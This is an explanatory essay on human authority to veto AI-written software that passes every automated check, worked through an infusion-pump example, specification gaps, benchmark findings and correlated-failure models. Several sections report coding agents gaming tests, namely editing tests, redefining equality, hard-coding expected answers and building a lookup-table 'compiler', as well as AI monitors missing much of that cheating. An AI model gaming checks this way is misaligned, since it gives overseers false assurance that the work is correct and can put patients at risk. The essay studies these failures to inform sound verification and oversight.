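# Human authority to reject AI-generated software that passes every automated check

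## What it means to reject software that has passed its checks

The authority to reject, or veto, is a person's recognised right to stop the release of software that meets every automated criterion. Software teams have long run automated checks before a release, but for most of that time people wrote the code, reviewed one another's work and made the final decision. AI systems now do much of the writing and checking. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how such an agent can interpret a written description, build the software, test it, repair what fails and declare it ready. Whether a person should still be able to reject the software at the end of that process matters most where a failure could kill someone.

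### From a request to a release

Suppose nurses report that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, restarts its programme from the beginning after a power cut, so a patient can receive part of a dose twice. The nurses' requirement is that an interruption never adds to the dose. An engineer turns this into a specification, the written statement against which every later check will run: on restart, the pump shall read from memory how much it has delivered and deliver only the rest.

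Sion and April, borrowing from the requirements theorists Zave and Jackson, write down exactly how the two relate. Let R be the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the product will run, and P the program. Development has succeeded when

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S.

This means that the specification (S) and the assumptions (W) together guarantee what people need, and that the program (P) satisfies the specification. For the pump, one of the assumptions is that the memory still holds the right number when the power comes back. Checking a program against its specification tests only whether P ⊨ S.

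The agent now edits the code, writes tests, runs them and repeats until everything it can see passes. A test pairs an input with an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. For example, the agent might choose to cut the power after 40 of 100 millilitres and work out that the software should then deliver 60 more, in which case it has supplied both the input and the oracle.

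More checks follow, and none needs human judgement when it runs. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags known patterns of error, such as reading a variable before setting it. Codacy's *Code Review Is Dead*, a blog post from a company that sells such tools, describes the usual sequence: style and syntax rules, static and security analysis, then tests and their coverage (how much of the code they exercise). A failure at any check blocks the merge, which adds a change to the main body of code.

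Other techniques are more demanding. Mutation analysis measures how well the tests detect faults by making many slightly broken copies of the program and counting how many the tests catch. Property-based testing checks a rule over thousands of generated cases instead of single examples, such as the rule that the total never exceeds the prescribed dose when the power fails. Fuzzing feeds the program malformed or unexpected inputs to see what breaks. Where nobody can state the exact right answer, metamorphic testing checks whether the results of different runs are related as they should be. For instance, if the drug is twice as concentrated, half the volume should carry the same dose.

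An AI reviewer may also read the change, much as a colleague would. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one read every proposed change before it merges. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would be a real gain, but the estimate comes from Anthropic's own analysis of its past incidents, and the review would still have missed the other two thirds.

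For the most critical guarantees there may be a proof, a mathematical argument that the code satisfies a stated property for every possible input. A program can check each step. Sion and April would let a proof replace testing as evidence wherever the code allows it. But a proof that the pump never exceeds the dose still depends on the specification's definition of the dose and on the memory behaving as assumed.

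Sion and April propose that the person deciding whether to release the software receive a report listing each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, along with the strength of the evidence and what the tests left out. They refuse to combine these findings into a single trust score because there is no empirical basis for adding up such different kinds of evidence. In their example, retrying a payment charges the customer twice. The recommendation is to block the change, which doesn't require a veto. The veto starts to matter once the agent has fixed the retry and the recommendation changes to release.

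Some designs involve no person at this point. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) proposes a small local model whose output must pass an external acceptance layer. That layer applies fixed rules and holds the authority to release the software. Products such as pumps and aircraft may also need certification after release and before use. Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or accredited body, that the product or the process behind it meets stated requirements.

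### Rejecting, waiving, overriding and halting

People use "human override" to mean at least four powers, which differ in when someone can use them and in what the checks have shown by that point.

| Power | When | State of the checks | For the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | Before release | All passed | The new software stays off the wards |
| Waiving | Before release | At least one failed | The software goes out anyway |
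| Overriding | In operation | Already settled | A nurse replaces the pump's rate with her own |
| Halting | In operation | Already settled | Someone stops the pump |

Organisations can easily believe they have given people the power to reject software when they have given them a different kind of control. *GURU* (2026), a description of a multi-agent AI system for engineering and operations, lists several kinds. Operators approve satellite manoeuvres to avoid collisions. People review air-traffic advice before acting on it, and authority stays with the controllers and the US aviation regulator. For a small nuclear reactor, there is a design for escalation to a human. All of these controls apply to what a system does once it is running. Being allowed to ignore a bad advisory does not give a controller a say in whether the software that produced it goes into service.

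Halting software is a different safeguard from rejecting it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, counts last-resort authority to halt among the functions that must stay with people, along with authority over the specification and accountability for the result. But halting happens only after the software is running, when stopping it can also cause harm. Stopping an infusion pump ends an overdose, but it also ends the infusion, which the patient may need to stay alive. Nobody can simply switch off a flight-control computer in mid-air. The decision to release a system therefore matters more when stopping it later would be more harmful.

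Someone who may waive a failed test and ship the software may still have no right to reject software that passed. Common tools obscure this distinction. Code-hosting services can require a person's approval before a merge, and Codacy lists a missing approval among the things that keep the merge button locked. The approver therefore has a means of rejecting a change, but whether she has the authority depends on what happens when she withholds approval and every check has passed.

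The curl project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, already requires this kind of human approval. Its maintainer writes in *A human in control* (2026) that nothing is merged until people judge it fit. He concedes that humans err easily and that more tests and more people checking only lower the error rate.

### What counts as high-consequence

A high-consequence system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or large or irreversible damage. An infusion pump qualifies because delivering a drug at the wrong rate can kill the patient. Flight-control software qualifies because it moves the surfaces that keep an aircraft in the air. A power-grid controller opens and closes circuits and balances supply against demand, so a mistake can black out a region and wreck equipment that takes a long time to replace.

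*Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) draws a similar line by asking whether anyone can put the error right afterwards. A misaligned button or a miscalculated discount is benign on this test, since the seller can fix it and apologise. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients lethal overdoses because of a timing error in its software, and nobody could undo that harm. Seemann also classes a traffic signal stuck at red as benign, which seems too lenient for a busy junction. The harm an error causes depends on where the software is used, so the same few lines of code can be harmless in one product and deadly in another.

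Some developers are also content to stop reading code because they can fix problems after they appear. *Software 2.0* is by a developer who runs a security-critical project, a parser that helps decide which computer commands an AI agent may execute, without reading its code. He tries pre-release builds in his own tool, sees regressions, and finds that a day or two of work with agents reveals new patterns in the failures. This approach is sensible where failures do little harm, but a pump maker cannot wait for double doses to show up in hospital patients.

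### How much code AI writes

Large developers' published figures for AI's share of their code are all self-reported. Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026. The company's stock-market prospectus gives more than 90% of code "contributions" for September. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus does not define a contribution and warns that outsiders have not verified several of the company's internal metrics. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of new code at 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval and up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Yandex, the Russian search company, gave a figure of 90% of new lines for November 2026, according to Sostav's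 *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*, but this counts lines that engineers produced with AI's help.

AI companies' self-reported figures warrant caution. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that autumn 2025 reports of AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code were probably not true at the time. Measurements from outside the companies are lower and older. Fortune (2026) cites a study published in *Science* that January, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the largest code-hosting service. EconoTimes also reports a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. None of these figures is specific to high-consequence software, so they do not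 show how much AI-written code runs in pumps or aircraft.

AI coding tools are putting human review under strain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when firms adopted AI tools to isolate the tools' effect. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully reach output because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic also describes human review as its new bottleneck. AI agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

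A queue like that gives managers a reason to remove whatever causes it. In *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*, 杨 (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's platform engineering team said in October 2026 that agents there already repair tests without human intervention. She said the company is considering how to let them change the codebase directly, though engineering managers remain cautious. Having a person involved doesn't guarantee that the work is checked, either. In the records behind *Soei* (2026), a proposal for tracking what coding agents do, every episode had a human at the end of it, but about one in four of those that changed code still finished unverified.

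### Why refuse software that passes?

Suppose the pump's new software has passed every check and a reviewer still rejects it. If the checks are good, her refusal looks arbitrary, because she is setting her own unease against evidence that anyone can reproduce. If the checks are inadequate, improving them seems better than relying on her, since a better test would also protect every later release and would not depend on her being there.

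Experienced programmers take seriously the case for relying on automated checks instead of reading the code. Robert C. Martin, whose influential book *Clean Code* promoted readable code, announced in July 2026 that he no longer read what his agents wrote and relied on an extensive set of tests and metrics instead. Seemann, who quotes him and notes that Martin has since retreated somewhat, began as a sceptic and now accepts half the argument. Human review also missed problems, so an automated process should be judged by whether it does better than people did. Some early evidence suggests that it can. Pichai says that in the four weeks after Google introduced its Argon system, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to withdraw about a third fewer after merging. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, which reports the figures, cautions that they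 cannot show how much of the improvement is due to AI or whether it will last.

When a good reason for rejecting software is not yet covered by a check, the reviewer has to decide before anyone has written the missing test. Any good reason for refusing can be stated, and once stated it can usually become a check, so it is nearly right to say that a veto expresses either a bad reason or a missing test. Rejecting the software keeps it off the wards while somebody writes that test, so a veto is compatible with improving the checks.

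Rejection here also assumes that the reviewer's reason concerns the program. The reviewer may have noticed that the specification asks for the wrong thing, or that one older model of pump loses its memory in a power cut. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski, Santos and Sarma, 2026) says that many consequential requirements lie outside the software itself, in the constraints of a field, the harms to users or legal responsibility. It leaves people to judge whether a product serves the setting where it will be used. Its evidence is a single panel discussion among experts, so it offers informed opinion and does not measure how often such judgements matter.

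Accountability is another reason to give a person the power to reject software that has passed its checks. Seemann grants, for argument's sake, that full automation produces fewer defects than people do, but he notes that some would remain. When one of them does serious harm, he expects a court to look for whoever signed off the release. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a review of 23 studies, also finds that the literature consistently assumes engineers own the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all the checks. If they do, the person who signs must be free to refuse, or the signature means nothing. This argument doesn't show that the person will use the power well.

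Rejecting a release can also harm patients. The new pump software exists because the old version can repeat a dose, so if the reviewer rejects a sound release, patients stay on the faulty version until the dispute is resolved. A veto therefore has to prevent more harm than its delays cause. For that to happen, dangerous defects must get past the best checks a competent team can practically run, and the reviewer must be able to tell which releases contain them. Even if such defects get through, she may well be no better at spotting them than the checks were.

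## What passing every automated check leaves unproven

Every automated check compares a program with something a person or an agent wrote, such as a specification, an expected output or a description of the hardware. If that is wrong or incomplete, dangerous software can pass. Sion and April find four gaps between what people need and how the product behaves in use, and better checks can close only some of them.

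### Four gaps between the need and the product

The two conditions for success were S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S. The requirement gap opens when the specification omits or misstates part of the need. The model gap opens when the assumptions are false where the product runs, so a patient can be harmed even though S ∧ W ⊨ R holds formally. The conformance gap opens when the program does not satisfy the specification, so P ⊨ S fails. The evaluation gap lies between the specification and the tests the builder can see, because a finite set of tests covers only part of the specification.

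| Gap | Lies between | How it could harm a pump patient | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The need and the specification | After a power cut, a nurse moves the drug to a spare pump, which has no record of the dose so far | A person approves what the evidence must show |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | After some power cuts, the program delivers more than the rest of the dose | Independent tests or a proof |
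| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | The tests try only the power cuts that the program handles correctly | Tests that the builder never sees |
| Model | The assumed and the real environment | An older pump loses its memory when the power fails | Evidence from use |

Sion and April think that checking a program against its specification can close only one of the four gaps, the conformance gap. Withholding tests from the builder addresses the evaluation gap. The other two gaps concern whether the specification and the assumptions were the right ones to check against, and a test derived from a mistaken specification repeats the mistake. Sion and April leave these gaps to human approval and to evidence from the running product. For a pump, that evidence may be an injured patient. A reviewer who knows that nurses swap pumps during power cuts could raise the problem before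 release, but no test written from the specification would reveal it.

### A program that passes and gives too much

Suppose the agent wants to reduce wear on the pump's memory chip, so it saves the running total only after every 10 millilitres. If the pump has really delivered d millilitres when the power fails, the memory holds

m(d) = 10 × ⌊d/10⌋,

which is d rounded down to a multiple of ten. For a prescription of 100 millilitres, the pump then delivers 100 − m(d) after the restart. The agent tests power cuts at 10, 40 and 90 millilitres, and each time the simulated patient receives exactly 100. A cut at 47 would leave 40 in the memory. The pump would deliver 60 more, and the patient would receive 107.

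The agent's property-based test misses this even though it tries thousands of different cuts, because it calculates the total by adding the saved figure to the volume delivered after the restart. For a cut at 47 that gives 40 + 60 = 100, so the test passes, as it will for every other cut. Static analysis finds nothing because the code contains no known pattern of error. The tests run every line, so coverage is complete.

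Seven extra millilitres may do no harm, depending on the drug. But each badly timed power cut can add almost 10, so five in one night could add nearly half the prescribed dose. With this program, almost every interruption adds to the dose, although the nurses asked that none do.

### How large the evaluation gap can be

Sion and April define the evaluation gap of a development process as

Δ = Pr[P passes all visible tests] − Pr[P passes all hidden tests],

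where the hidden tests come from the same specification but the builder never sees them. If a process turns out 100 programs that all pass the visible tests, and 80 of them also pass the hidden ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. A hidden test that cut the power at 47 millilitres and weighed the fluid leaving the pump would expose the faulty program. A gap of zero is still weak reassurance, because the hidden tests are also finite and share the specification's mistakes. Neither set would include the spare pump.

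Sion and April found no such gap in their experiment, in which a strong builder produced no faulty program, so the evidence for large gaps comes from harder tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 such tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap for each program by comparing the shares of visible and hidden tests it passes.

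The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with gpt-5.2-codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. Visible scores were close to perfect in almost every case. With Claude Code, hidden scores were roughly 43 to 48 points lower, whichever method the researchers used to search for better versions of the program. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, but it remained even for the strongest.

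The worst gaps were also larger on larger programs. Where the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, no gap exceeded 21 points, but above 25,000 lines the largest gap was 100 points. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Part of the trend probably comes from thinner test coverage of the larger programs. SpecBench has about 53 visible tests for each small task and 54 for each large one, or one test per 100 lines for the small tasks and one per 840 for the large ones. A competent pump maker would test far more densely and probably have a smaller gap.

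Adding more tests does not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points on a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions, and barely changed on several other tasks. Giving the agents longer to search didn't remove the gap either. Extra tests seem to help when an agent could already build the right thing and needed only a signal, but much less when the combination is hard to build.

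### Why the builder's own tests are weak evidence

An agent that tests its own work can mislead itself, or the people relying on it, in three ways. One is by treating the tests as a target. The agent will stop at any program that passes them, and many more programs pass a set of tests than satisfy the specification behind it. The tests then act as a reward that the agent can earn without doing what the user wanted.

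In an extreme case on the compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of about 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the lookup table scored higher.

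Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents satisfy a test that contradicts the specification. They altered tests from two existing sets of coding tasks, either by changing a single expected answer or by adding a test that required a different answer for the same input. They told the agents to put the specification first, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions.

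Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, two Claude Sonnet models and Qwen3-Coder. On tasks spread over several files, GPT-5 passed 76% of those whose tests included one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the tasks with contradictory tests. On small, self-contained problems whose tests included one wrong answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that every comparison came out true, or recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer.

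Simple precautions greatly reduced cheating. On small problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger tasks, allowing it to stop and flag the problem for a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at legitimate tasks. AI monitors that read the agents' work were less dependable, catching 42% to 65% of the cheating on the larger tasks.

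All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Zhao and colleagues, who used newer models, found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. They count such failures as "reward hacking", which seems misleading because the agent may simply have been unable to build the whole system. The cause matters little for a release decision, because programs with either problem can pass every visible test.

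Even without pressure to pass the checks, a builder can misread the specification and write both the code and the tests from that misreading. In the pump example, the agent took "how much it has delivered" to mean the figure in memory and used the same figure to calculate the total its tests expected, so the code and the tests agree but are both wrong. Having a separate agent write the tests helps only if that agent forms its own reading of the specification, which it won't do if it starts from the builder's code or notes. Even then, two copies of the same model may misread it in the same way.

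Even a builder that understands the specification perfectly tests only what it thinks of. Sion and April describe a payment service that had to recognise repeated requests from the same user so that a retry would not charge them twice. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested what happened when the user came back in a new session. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the service's record of the request to the session, all the builder's tests still passed. Incomplete tests do no harm while the program is correct, but they do when a later change breaks the untested behaviour and the same tests still pass.

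### What a proof adds

Unlike a set of tests, a machine-checked proof doesn't depend on which cases somebody tried. It offers no protection against proving the wrong statement. The faulty pump program can even come with a valid proof. For every d,

m(d) + (100 − m(d)) = 100,

so the saved figure plus the volume delivered after the restart always equals the prescription. This is the agent's property-based test turned into a theorem. It is true whatever the memory holds, and would be true of a pump that never saved anything. The nurses need a different theorem:

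d + (100 − m(d)) ≤ 100.

This simplifies to d ≤ m(d). Since m(d) is d rounded down, the inequality holds only when d is a multiple of ten. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and find the fault. A proof is therefore excellent evidence about the conformance gap, provided someone has read the theorem and agreed that it expresses what the specification means.

Suppose the agent now repairs the program so that it saves continuously, and proves the right theorem. The number d in that theorem is a quantity inside the program. Whether it equals the amount of fluid that entered the patient depends on the motor and the tubing. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the processor carries out the instructions as its designers intended. Engineers can sometimes prove parts of these assumptions too, but only measurement can support claims about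 the physical pump.

The same difficulty affects systems with no moving parts. Sion and April expect the model gap to dominate in distributed systems, data migrations, configuration and concurrency (several operations running at once). Their sample report on the payment service lists simultaneous retries on different servers as "not verified" because the test environment doesn't include them.

A reviewer who wants to reject a formally verified release should look for faults in the theorem and its assumptions, since the individual proof steps are sound.

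### What maintainers turn down

Some of the best evidence on why people reject code that passes its tests comes from open-source software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether an agent has solved each one. In a comparison published in March 2026, four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn, one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed code changes, covering 95 tasks. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis concerned the changes that had passed the grader.

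The maintainers accepted each change or asked for more work, and gave their main reason, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The comparison counts 68% acceptance as a score of 100%, so a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

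Only some of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes bear on safety. They recorded a failure of core functionality when a change did not solve the problem or contained bugs, and used a separate category for changes that broke other code. Both kinds of failure had passed the tests, and in a pump either could injure someone. The remaining named category, code quality, covered verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. Poor style can make a later mistake more likely, but it doesn't change the dose the pump delivers now. The rejections therefore don't show that half of all passing changes are dangerous.

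The maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting changes also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more functional failures among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the grader with earlier models passed, and the maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

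The agents were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools. Their verdicts were noisy, since they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted. They rated most of those changes as nearly ready, though, so many of the rejections may have concerned small points. Even so, anyone who gives a reviewer a veto should expect some false rejections.

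The newest agent in that comparison dates from 2025. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested later agents in June 2026 for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker, a criterion that would stop a merge outright, and other changes earn a weighted score. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

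These figures are not rates of malfunction either. One task required a single function to print every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer had made proper use of the function a blocker, because a later edit to the function would not change the lines printed directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes a revised version, confirms that the score combines correct behaviour with style and project conventions, so nobody can calculate from it how often the code would have failed in use.

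Newer models do better but still fall short of the maintainers' standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from late October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8%, compared with 53.3%. Cognition attributes the remaining failures to models not inferring what users intend or not respecting unstated constraints. Those are requirement-gap problems, although Cognition sells products in this market and its explanation is a judgement from experience with them.

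FrontierCode also partly supports the idea that a reviewer's good reasons can become checks. Much of what the maintainers cared about became a check, with a language model grading matters of style. This took more than 40 hours of expert work on each task, and the resulting criteria cover only what the maintainers thought to include.

### Checks that reject correct work

Automated checks also sometimes reject correct code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, which counts a task as solved when tests that failed on the old code now pass and tests that passed before still pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% of them are broken.

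OpenAI began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. Other tasks had instructions that omitted something the tests required or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. A correct program could fail in any of these cases. OpenAI reports similar problems in SWE-bench Verified and has withdrawn its advice to use SWE-bench Pro instead.

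The maintainers' comparison gives a lower estimate for SWE-bench Verified. A small side check of 27 tasks found only one where the grader had rejected a valid change. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how common the problem is. A pump maker's own tests should also be better than ones that benchmark designers adapted from old projects. Still, programmers everywhere write tests with one solution in mind, and those tests can fail a different solution that works equally well.

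Overly strict tests can also make the evaluation gap look larger than it is, because a correct program fails if a hidden test demands something that the specification leaves open. For each task, SpecBench includes a reference program that passes both sets of tests. This proves that a program can pass them, but not that every correct program will.

Passing scores can also mislead. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, warns that agents with open access to the internet or a project's history can look up the known fix to an old problem. An agent's high score may then partly reflect its ability to find fixes rather than write them. A new pump has no published fix to find, so an agent's record on old problems may overstate how well it will do on the pump's software.

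OpenAI's audit also found tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This fault matters most to someone deciding whether to reject software that passed every test. The engineers and the AI-assisted review covered the same flagged tasks. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, more than twice the AI-assisted review's 4.1%. No independent answer shows which group was right, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

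## Whether the final judge has to be a person

Imperfect checks are a reason to want another judge that does not repeat the builder's mistakes, but they do not by themselves show that the judge must be human. A scale that weighed the fluid leaving the pump would have exposed the faulty program without human involvement, whereas a tired engineer reading the agent's tests might have approved them. A different AI model, an analysis tool or a proof might also provide independent assurance. Ghanem, who wants people to keep some powers over automated software, regards this as the strongest objection to his own case. A defender of the human veto therefore has to show either that people catch defects that machines miss, or that deciding on a release involves more than catching defects.

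### Why two checks can share a blind spot

A second judge is useful if it catches the defects that reach it, and these can be much harder to catch than defects in general. Ghanem makes this precise with a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Let x be a change to the software, drawn at random from those the builder will really face. Write b(x) for the probability that the builder puts a certain kind of defect into x, and t(x) for the probability that the verifier misses such a defect if it is there. If chance affects the two separately once x is fixed, a defect arises and escapes with probability b(x)t(x). Averaging over all changes gives

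P(escape) = E[bt] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E stands for an average. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is the average of the product bt minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive when the verifier tends to be weak on the same changes as the builder. Multiplying a 1% error rate by a 10% miss rate to get one escape per thousand changes assumes that the covariance is zero.

If b(x) is the chance that the builder gets change x wrong and t(x) is the chance that the verifier misses the error, the covariance of b and t will rarely be negative. When both parties do worse on harder changes, b(x) − b(y) and t(x) − t(y) never have opposite signs for any two changes x and y, so their product is never negative. The average of that product over randomly chosen pairs is 2Cov(b, t), so the covariance cannot be negative either. This holds for human teams as much as for machines. Ghanem adds a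 reason that applies to AI in particular. A builder and a verifier that learned from the same material may share a sense of what normal code looks like, which would make the verifier unlikely to flag the flawed patterns that the builder is likely to write.

The coincident-failure ratio measures the damage:

ρ = P(escape) / (E[b]E[t]).

The ratio is the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own defects divided by its miss rate on defects that someone planted independently. A value of 1 means the builder and verifier fail independently, and a higher value means they tend to fail together. The ratio can fall below 1 if the verifier is strongest where the builder is weakest. Littlewood and Miller, who extended the theory in 1989, showed that deliberately different methods can achieve this.

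### An example with invented numbers

Suppose nine in ten changes to the pump's software are routine, such as rewording an alarm, and one in ten is hard, such as altering what happens when the power fails mid-dose.

| Kind of change | Share of changes | Builder errs | Verifier misses | Escapes, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.045% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 60% | 1.2% |

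On average, the builder introduces a defect in 2.9% of changes, and the verifier misses 10.5% of defects. If these errors were independent, 0.30% of changes would contain a defect that the verifier missed. The actual rate is 1.25%, about four times as high (ρ ≈ 4). The 10% of changes that are hard account for 96% of the missed defects.

Now add a final judge who sees whatever the first verifier let through.

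| Final judge | Escapes that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| A second verifier with the same weaknesses | 0.72% |
| A person who misses 30% of defects everywhere | 0.37% |
| A different machine that misses 30% everywhere | 0.37% |
| A person who misses 25% in routine changes and 75% in hard ones | 0.91% |

The person is a better final judge than the second verifier, because nearly every defect that reaches the final judge is in a hard change, where the second verifier misses 60% of defects. A manager who tested the candidates on planted defects would probably choose the second verifier anyway, because it misses only 10.5% on average, compared with the person's 30%.

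Her advantage depends on her misses not following the machine's. The person in the last row also misses 30% on average, but she misses most where the machine does, and she leaves more defects than the second verifier would. The example favors the second verifier too, by assuming that the two machines miss defects independently within each kind of change. An exact copy that always returned the same verdict would catch nothing more. The example also ignores the sound releases that any extra judge will reject.

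The fourth row illustrates the objection. A machine with the same flat miss rate as the person does exactly as well, so the calculated result doesn't depend on the judge being human.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers were testing the assumption of independence long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method works well if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and in 1984 the researchers ran all 27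 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of these tests eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 joint failures, a figure worked back from the paper's test statistic. Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

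Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one small program and accept that voting may still help, though less than the theory predicted. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio of actual to expected joint failures was higher for the students' programs, but it depends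 heavily on which programs are pooled. The agents' 13 programs in Pascal, the language the students used, had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with about 387 for a single program. But more than half of the single programs never failed, while one failed 10,469 times and produced over half of all single-program failures, so outvoting that one program greatly lowers the average. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, calculated from the study's totals, and none had more than 419. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the individual mistakes but left one shared mistake.

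That mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will hold them, so these programs could wrongly report that the points did not fit. If two programs in a group of three make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote.

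One specification is limited evidence, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests, then calculated how much of the improvement expected if programs failed independently was achieved by majority vote. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of that improvement, or 24% when all five came from the same model. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

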